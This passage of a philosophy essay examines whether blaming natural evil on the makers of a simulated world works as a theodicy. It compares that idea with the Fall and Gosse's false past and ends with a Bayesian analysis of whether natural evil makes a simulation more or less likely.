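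Hudson did not intend the hypertime story as a theodicy. In *Science, Skepticism, Scripture, and Supertasks* (2017), he explains that he is not a literalist about Genesis, but wants to show that science has not refuted even the literal reading, because we don't know that the story is false. So Crummett doesn't criticize Hudson, but asks what would happen if somebody used the story to explain natural evil.

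One difficulty is that the story would require a controversial view of time. Hudson says that it doesn't need the growing block, since it also works if past, present and future are equally real, but it does need hypertime. The greater difficulty is explaining why God would make the replacement, which adds hundreds of millions of years of suffering to the past and leads almost everyone who knows the science to conclude that Genesis is not literally true. Hudson gives no reason for the replacement, and he doesn't need one for his purposes.

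In *Mission Impossible?*, Madueme (2017) compares Hudson with Gosse and argues that a God who rewrites the past also seems to be a deceiver. Hudson answers that his hypothesis casts no doubt on scientific findings about the past, because in the block that exists now the dinosaurs really lived. The charge of deception is therefore weaker against Hudson than against Gosse. But a theodicy then has to account for the dinosaurs' suffering, a problem Gosse avoids because his dinosaurs never lived.

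### Simulations that started late

The simulation solution has no historical problem. If the simulators ran our world from the Big Bang onwards, they had already done wrong when the first animal felt pain. The solution is compatible with all the dates that geologists and palaeontologists give, provided that we take these scientists to be describing simulated processes.

In a footnote, Crummett suggests that the simulators may have wanted "to get to the good stuff" and so not simulated the long ages without life. The observable universe would then be much younger than scientists think. Simulators interested only in people could also have skipped the dinosaurs and left us fossils of animals that never lived in our world.

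This false past resembles Gosse's, but the programmers, rather than God, would be misleading us. Gosse has to explain why a perfectly good being would plant false evidence, and theists since at least Descartes have thought that God would not deceive us in this way. We have no similar reason to expect programmers to be honest. If they didn't care whether we suffered, they probably wouldn't care whether our beliefs about geology were true. God would have permitted their deception as he permits human forgeries, and a defender of the free will theodicy can count it among the wrongs that the programmers were free to commit.

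Unlike Gosse's defense of a recent creation, the simulation solution also doesn't depend on a false past. If the makers simulated the dinosaurs, they are to blame for the dinosaurs' suffering, and if they started the simulation later, there was no such suffering to explain. But a late start would raise doubts about how much we know of history.

### How human sin could cause earthquakes

Even if all suffering had come after the first sin, it would be hard to see what human disobedience has to do with the movement of the Earth's crust or the diet of tigers. Crummett calls this the connection problem.

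Murray raises a fragility objection to the suggestion that nature falls into disorder when humans do wrong because God set it up that way. God would have had to make the order of nature depend on human good behaviour, which looks like "a puzzling defect in creation" unless it was unavoidable or served some greater good. Similarly, if a builder designed a house to collapse whenever a tenant told a lie, we may blame the tenant for lying, but the builder would still have to justify the design.

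Cutter and Swenson think that a free will theodicy can answer some of these questions. Its defenders already believe that it is good for creatures to have real responsibility and to share in God's work as creator, and humans would have a great deal of both if the condition of nature depended on their choices. But Cutter and Swenson find this arrangement extremely awkward, as though God made a perfect world and then added a "ruin everything" button, which he commanded us not to press. They compare him to a father who builds something impressive out of Lego, hands his daughter a hammer and leaves it up to her whether to smash it. They think a better father would give her the bricks and let her decide whether to build. In their own omission theodicy, God similarly leaves an unfinished world to angels or aliens, who fail to cultivate it.

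They also argue that responsibility is worth less to someone who cannot understand what is at stake. If a five-year-old controlled the American nuclear arsenal and didn't press the red button because she vaguely sensed that doing so would be bad, she would have gained very little from that responsibility, and everyone else would have been at terrible risk. The first humans may have had about as little understanding of what depended on them.

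This defense of fragility also does not help much with the historical problem. If nature broke down because humans sinned, it should have broken down afterwards. To attribute prehistoric suffering to human sin, a defender apparently has to say that God disordered the world himself, as Dembski does.

Crummett accepts that humans could still be to blame if God introduced predators and earthquakes because of the Fall. Suppose I tie people to trolley tracks so that you can save five of them only by diverting the trolley and killing one. If you divert it, you cause that death, but I am to blame for it. However, you have an excellent reason to divert the trolley, because doing so saves five lives. A defender of the Fall explanation has to say what comparable reason the Fall gave God to introduce predators and earthquakes.

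Historically, the most popular answer is that natural evils are a punishment. Genesis 3:14–19, where God curses the ground because of Adam's sin, gives this some support. Crummett repeats the objection he made to Dembski, that much of the punishment falls on creatures incapable of doing wrong. God could presumably punish only the guilty. If for some reason he couldn't, it is far from clear that he should hurt the innocent on such a scale rather than let the wicked go unpunished during their lives on Earth.

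Blaming the makers of a simulation raises no comparable puzzle. If someone designs a planet with an unstable crust and puts conscious beings on it, some of them will suffer in earthquakes. God only had to let intelligent creatures build dangerous things, without tying earthquakes to anyone's moral record or sending them as a punishment. The makers would presumably also have understood the consequences better than the first humans did, although the comparison with the five-year-old still partly applies to reckless programmers who didn't know their creations would be conscious.

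## Objections to blaming natural evil on simulators, and the replies

The simulation solution may avoid the problems with blaming natural evil on demons or the Fall but still have problems of its own. Crummett leaves these to future research. Dainton answers several of them in *Natural Evil*. David Chalmers, a philosopher at New York University, answers others in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously* (2024), where he defends the simulation hypothesis but doesn't offer it as a theodicy.

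### Doubts about the past and the future

One worry is that if we live in a simulation, nearly everything we believe is false. Dainton and Chalmers both deny this. In a computed world, a table is a stable pattern in the computer that gives the right experiences to anyone who looks. Chalmers thinks people in such a world are right to believe in tables, even if they don't know what tables are made of. Dainton adds that theists already think everything depends on God, so they can hardly deny that a world is real just because it depends on something more basic.

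This reply works for a simulation about as large and as old as our world seems to be. Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, worries about smaller ones in *Let's hope we're not living in a simulation* (2024). A simulation might contain a single city, with a false screen at its edge and false memories for anyone who comes back from a trip. Or it might have begun on 1 April 2024, complete with fossils, old buildings and memories of childhood. Makers who cared only about one city or one decade might not want to use the resources needed to simulate a whole planet over billions of years. Schwitzgebel gives the simulation hypothesis a probability of only 0.1% to 1%. But he thinks that if it is true, there is a substantial chance, perhaps 10% or perhaps 90%, that our world is small enough to make many of our important beliefs false.

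Chalmers replies that false memories need a source. Suppose he remembers a long video call with Schwitzgebel in California, but the simulation contains only New York. Chalmers would probably have noticed a crude imitation of Schwitzgebel, so the makers would need something close to a full simulation of him, of everyone else New Yorkers have talked to at length, and of those people's acquaintances. The simulation would soon have to cover the whole planet. Schwitzgebel suggests that the makers could fix inconsistencies afterwards by rewriting people's memories. Chalmers treats this as a separate worry, since someone could also tamper with ordinary brains, though he admits that code may be easier to alter.

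Simulations of one person in a room for a few minutes avoid the difficulty about memories, but they contain very few people. If there were a million of them for every simulated planet with a billion inhabitants, the planets would still hold a thousand times as many people as the rooms. Schwitzgebel accepts the arithmetic but says that the resources large simulations need may still matter. Chalmers answers that the million-to-one ratio already takes those resources into account. He is right, but nobody knows the real ratio, and at a billion to one the rooms and the planets would hold equal numbers of people. Chalmers himself allows at least a one in ten chance that our world is small, if it is a simulation.

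None of this gives us reason to think the simulation will continue. In *The Omission Theodicy*, Cutter and Swenson imagine a historian of the early twenty-first century who plans to switch off our simulation around 2030. The makers had to produce our memories and records of the past somehow, but we have none of the future. A simulation that stops in 2030 also contains as many people living today as one that runs for another thousand years, so being alive today isn't evidence for the longer one. Chalmers says only that belief in an imperfect creator might reasonably make us worry more about the world ending suddenly, and might also give us more hope of an afterlife.

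The simulation solution strengthens the worry that our world may soon be switched off, because it requires simulators who did wrong. Considerate simulators might hesitate to switch off a world with billions of people in it, but we couldn't expect that of cruel or indifferent ones. A theist may still find comfort in trusting God to look after the people whose world ends, but that trust gives no reason to think the world will exist in ten years.

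### Grounds for believing in God

If our world is a kind of fiction, its scriptures may be fiction too, and the solution would then undermine the belief it is meant to protect. Dainton calls this problem potentially fatal, but he replies that a simulation can be accurate. Christians who are sure that the Bible is essentially true can suppose that our world closely resembles base reality. Both would have broadly similar laws of nature, social histories and technologies, and the events of the Bible would have counterparts in base reality. The only exceptions would be the parts that involve natural evils.

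These exceptions would be extensive, because much of the biblical story depends on disease and famine. In the Gospels, Jesus cures people of leprosy, fever and blindness, and in Genesis a famine brings Jacob's family to Egypt.

Dainton mentions a precedent that suggests a better answer. According to the early Christian writer Irenaeus, the second-century Gnostic teacher Basilides held that lesser powers had made our world, and that the true God took pity on us and sent Christ into it. If God can act inside a world he did not make directly, the events of the Gospels, including the diseases they describe, could have happened in a simulation.

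Dainton also argues that most philosophical arguments for God would be just as strong if we lived in a simulation. The ontological argument is an attempt to prove God's existence from the idea of a being than which nothing greater can be conceived, and it doesn't depend on what our world is like. Cosmological arguments start from the question of why anything exists at all, which arises for base reality too. Torturing an innocent simulated person is wrong, so people who think objective morality requires God can still think so.

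Arguments from design are more vulnerable. If programmers chose our constants of nature, the fact that those constants permit life is evidence about the programmers, and we have never measured the constants of base reality. Dainton suggests that believers could point out that the laws of base reality must allow people to build whole worlds, but this is much less evidence than the detailed physics of our own universe.

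Dainton says that God could easily reveal himself to people in a simulation. But in a footnote he says that one advantage of the solution is that it explains why God seems hidden from us, because the simulators designed our world that way. These claims conflict, because if God can easily reach us, the simulators' design doesn't explain why so many people have no experience of him.

Cutter and Swenson raise a different religious objection, that the solution seems to weaken the doctrine that God created our universe. If our makers live in a simulation too, we might be many levels away from anything God made directly. Dainton accepts that God would not be directly responsible for our world, but says God would still be the creator of base reality. This reply will satisfy theists who need God only as the ultimate source of everything, however many levels there are, but not those who believe that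 God himself designed the Earth and its creatures. They have to give up that belief even if there is only one level of simulation, so further levels make little difference to them.

### Whether God would allow people to make worlds

We might expect a good God to choose laws of nature that prevent anyone from building an artificial world, because the technology is so easy to abuse. Dainton illustrates the danger with Iain Banks's novel *Surface Detail* (2010), in which machines torment billions of conscious people in virtual hells. He replies that the laws of our world already permit technologies that cause enormous suffering, and that simulations wouldn't obviously allow anything much worse. He adds that most simulated people may lead enjoyable and fulfilling lives.

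The comparison with existing technology is weak because a simulator can create new victims, while someone with a bomb can hurt only people who already exist. If computers can become as powerful as Bostrom estimates, one cruel programmer could cause more suffering than all the wars in history. God could have prevented this without overriding anyone's choices, by making a world in which computers cannot be conscious. We can't kill people by wishing them dead, and that limit doesn't seem to make us less free.

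In its general form, which Cutter and Swenson call the "just not worth it" problem, this difficulty is that the goods of freedom may not justify the risk of such horrible suffering. They admit that it affects free will theodicies in general, including their own. They suggest, among other things, that sharing in God's work as creator may be more valuable than we tend to think. This fits simulators even better than angels, since simulators make a whole world. But the simulators would get this benefit while other people took the risk. Some philosophers think that God may allow suffering only if the sufferers themselves ultimately benefit. Cutter and Swenson doubt that God is bound by this rule, and note that an afterlife might satisfy it.

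Dainton's point about fulfilling lives is more promising. If God had ruled out simulations, he would have ruled out everyone in them, including us if our world is a simulation. But the simulators could use the same defense. The blogger Philosophy Bear imagines a simulator who answers our complaints by asking, "Would you prefer you'd never existed?" She has a limited budget for a particular study, which she would lose if she simulated a paradise instead, and she has made sure that all the lives in her simulation are worth living. If this is a good excuse, she has done nothing wrong, and our diseases are natural evils. A defender of the simulation solution therefore has to say that the value of our lives helps to justify God in allowing simulations but doesn't excuse the simulators. This is possible if, for example, the simulators could have left out childhood cancer without spoiling their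 research.

### Whether people from a better world would simulate ours

The simulation solution requires base reality to contain far less natural evil than our world, and Dainton does not settle how it could. This requirement, combined with Crummett's doubts about evolution, also raises a problem about Bostrom's argument that neither Dainton nor Crummett discusses.

Bostrom's argument is about civilizations that simulate their own past. In Harris, *The simulation argument reconsidered*, the second of Bostrom's three possibilities is that posthuman civilizations almost never simulate their "evolutionary history (or variations thereof)". Our descendants might well simulate us, because we would be their ancestors. But if Crummett is right that evolution under our laws could hardly avoid disease and disasters, the people of base reality probably had different laws of nature or a lot of help from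 God. Their history was therefore probably very different from ours, without plagues or famines, so they would have no ancestors like us to simulate.

The word "variations" allows for simulations that differ somewhat from the simulators' own history. A historian in base reality could add disease to her society's history to see what would happen. Dainton similarly suggests that our makers may be running experiments to find out how a world like ours could contain less natural evil. But such experiments are only one of many projects they might choose, and an interest in their own ancestors wouldn't lead them to run millions of these simulations.

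In *The Problem of Evil and the Simulation Hypothesis*, Facal (2024) quotes figures from Chalmers's version of the simulation argument, which doesn't mention ancestors. If one in ten human-level populations eventually creates a thousand simulated populations of about its own size, simulated people will outnumber unsimulated people by a hundred to one. Chalmers also thinks scientists would have good reason to simulate universes with different laws, so people in a gentle world might well simulate harsher ones. But the hundred-to-one ratio includes everyone in gentle simulations, so we can't infer from it how many simulated people live with earthquakes and cancer.

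A defender can reply that the number of simulated people doesn't matter. If base reality contains no natural evil, then everyone who experiences natural evil lives in a simulation, however few they are. This is true, but the argument then depends on the assumption that God would not have made a world like ours directly, rather than on Bostrom's count of simulated people.

The defender also has to decide how similar base reality is to our world. Dainton's reply about scripture requires the two to have similar laws and social histories, and that similarity would also help Bostrom's argument. But the more similar the two worlds are, the harder it is to explain why only ours is full of disease.

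### Whether natural evil makes a simulation more or less likely

Dainton thinks belief in God makes the simulation argument much stronger, or "turbocharged". Someone who is convinced that God exists, thinks simulations are possible and knows no better explanation of natural evil should conclude that we almost certainly live in a simulation. This holds even if she doubts that our descendants will run many simulations of our century.

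Facal argues that natural evil makes it less likely that we live in a simulation. He applies the problem of evil to the simulators, who would have almost complete power over their simulation. They would also know nearly everything that happened in it, since a simulation nobody could observe would have no purpose. If they also cared about us, they would not let us suffer as we do.

Facal thinks the simulators would probably care about the conscious beings they simulate. He argues that only a cooperative civilization could build such a simulation, and that its members would have to treat one another well for cooperation to last. Over time, he thinks, a cooperative species extends its concern to outsiders. As evidence, he cites the long decline in deaths from war and murder, the abolition of slavery and torture, votes for women, and legal rights for animals. He expects that a more advanced civilization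 would have extended its concern further, to conscious beings in computers.

All this evidence comes from one species. Facal says that estimates of humanity's risk of extinction don't apply to every possible civilization, and the same seems true of humanity's moral progress. He also gives a general reason to expect altruism in any cooperative species, but it applies most clearly to partners in cooperation, and simulated people may have nothing to offer their makers.

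Facal considers several ways in which our world could still be a simulation:

- The makers may have set it going and been unable to intervene. He replies that decent makers would have programmed it to stop if the suffering became unbearable, but he accepts that we may not have reached that point.
- A single malicious person may have made it. He replies that one person would probably lack the resources to simulate a universe. This is unconvincing, because he accepts elsewhere in the article that a simulation could save computing power by filling in only what somebody observes.
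- Our suffering may benefit the makers' world enormously, for instance by teaching them how to prevent a pandemic. He has no definitive answer to this, but suggests that they could have used beings who don't feel anything.

He also replies, more generally, that each of these stories adds details to the simulation hypothesis and so makes it less probable. This is fair, but the probability need not fall far. In the earlier illustration of Bostrom's formula, there were a hundred simulated histories for every real one, and the chance of living in a simulation was about 99%. If only one in a hundred of those simulations contained evils like ours, there would be one such simulation for every real history, and the chance would be about 50%. If only one in ten thousand did, it would be about 1%.

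A defender of the simulation solution also can't use the story about benefits to the makers' world, at least if those benefits justify our suffering. Nor can they use Philosophy Bear's suggestion that our makers want to create as many different kinds of people as possible and give them all a happy afterlife. Such stories make a simulation more probable by making the simulators innocent, but the solution needs guilty ones. Schwitzgebel thinks that if our world has makers, they are probably "cruel or at best grossly irresponsible", since they could easily have improved it. But this claim is about what simulators would probably be like if they exist, and it doesn't make their existence more likely.

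Natural evil makes a simulation more likely only if we would expect it more in a simulation than in the alternative. Dainton and Facal disagree partly because they consider different alternatives. Facal compares a simulation with a world that nobody simulated, and he doesn't assume that God made that world, so disease there is no surprise. Dainton's theist compares a simulation with a world that a good God made directly, where disease would be very surprising.

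Suppose, with invented numbers, that a theist starts by giving the simulation hypothesis a probability of 1%. She thinks that evils like ours have a 50% chance of occurring if we live in a simulation and a 0.5% chance if we don't. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a simulation, given the evils, is:

(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.005) ≈ 0.50

Natural evil has raised the probability from 1% to about 50%. If she instead finds another theodicy fairly convincing, perhaps the one about negligent angels, and thinks that the evils have a 25% chance of occurring without a simulation, the probability rises only to about 2%. The table also shows the result if Facal persuades her that simulators would probably be kind, so that the evils have only a 5% chance of occurring in a simulation.

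| Her view | Chance of the evils if simulated | Chance of the evils if not | Resulting probability of a simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other good theodicy | 50% | 0.5% | about 50% |
| Another fairly good theodicy | 50% | 25% | about 2% |
| No other good theodicy, simulators probably kind | 5% | 0.5% | about 9% |
| Another fairly good theodicy, simulators probably kind | 5% | 25% | about 0.2% |

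In all four cases she is certain that God exists. Someone less certain might treat natural evil as evidence against God instead. Even in the first case, the probability of a simulation is well below Dainton's "almost certain". To reach 99% from the same starting point, she would have to think that evils like ours had only about a one in 20,000 chance of occurring in a world God made directly. In the last case, natural evil lowers the probability of a simulation from 1% to 0.2%, so even a convinced theist could agree with Facal.
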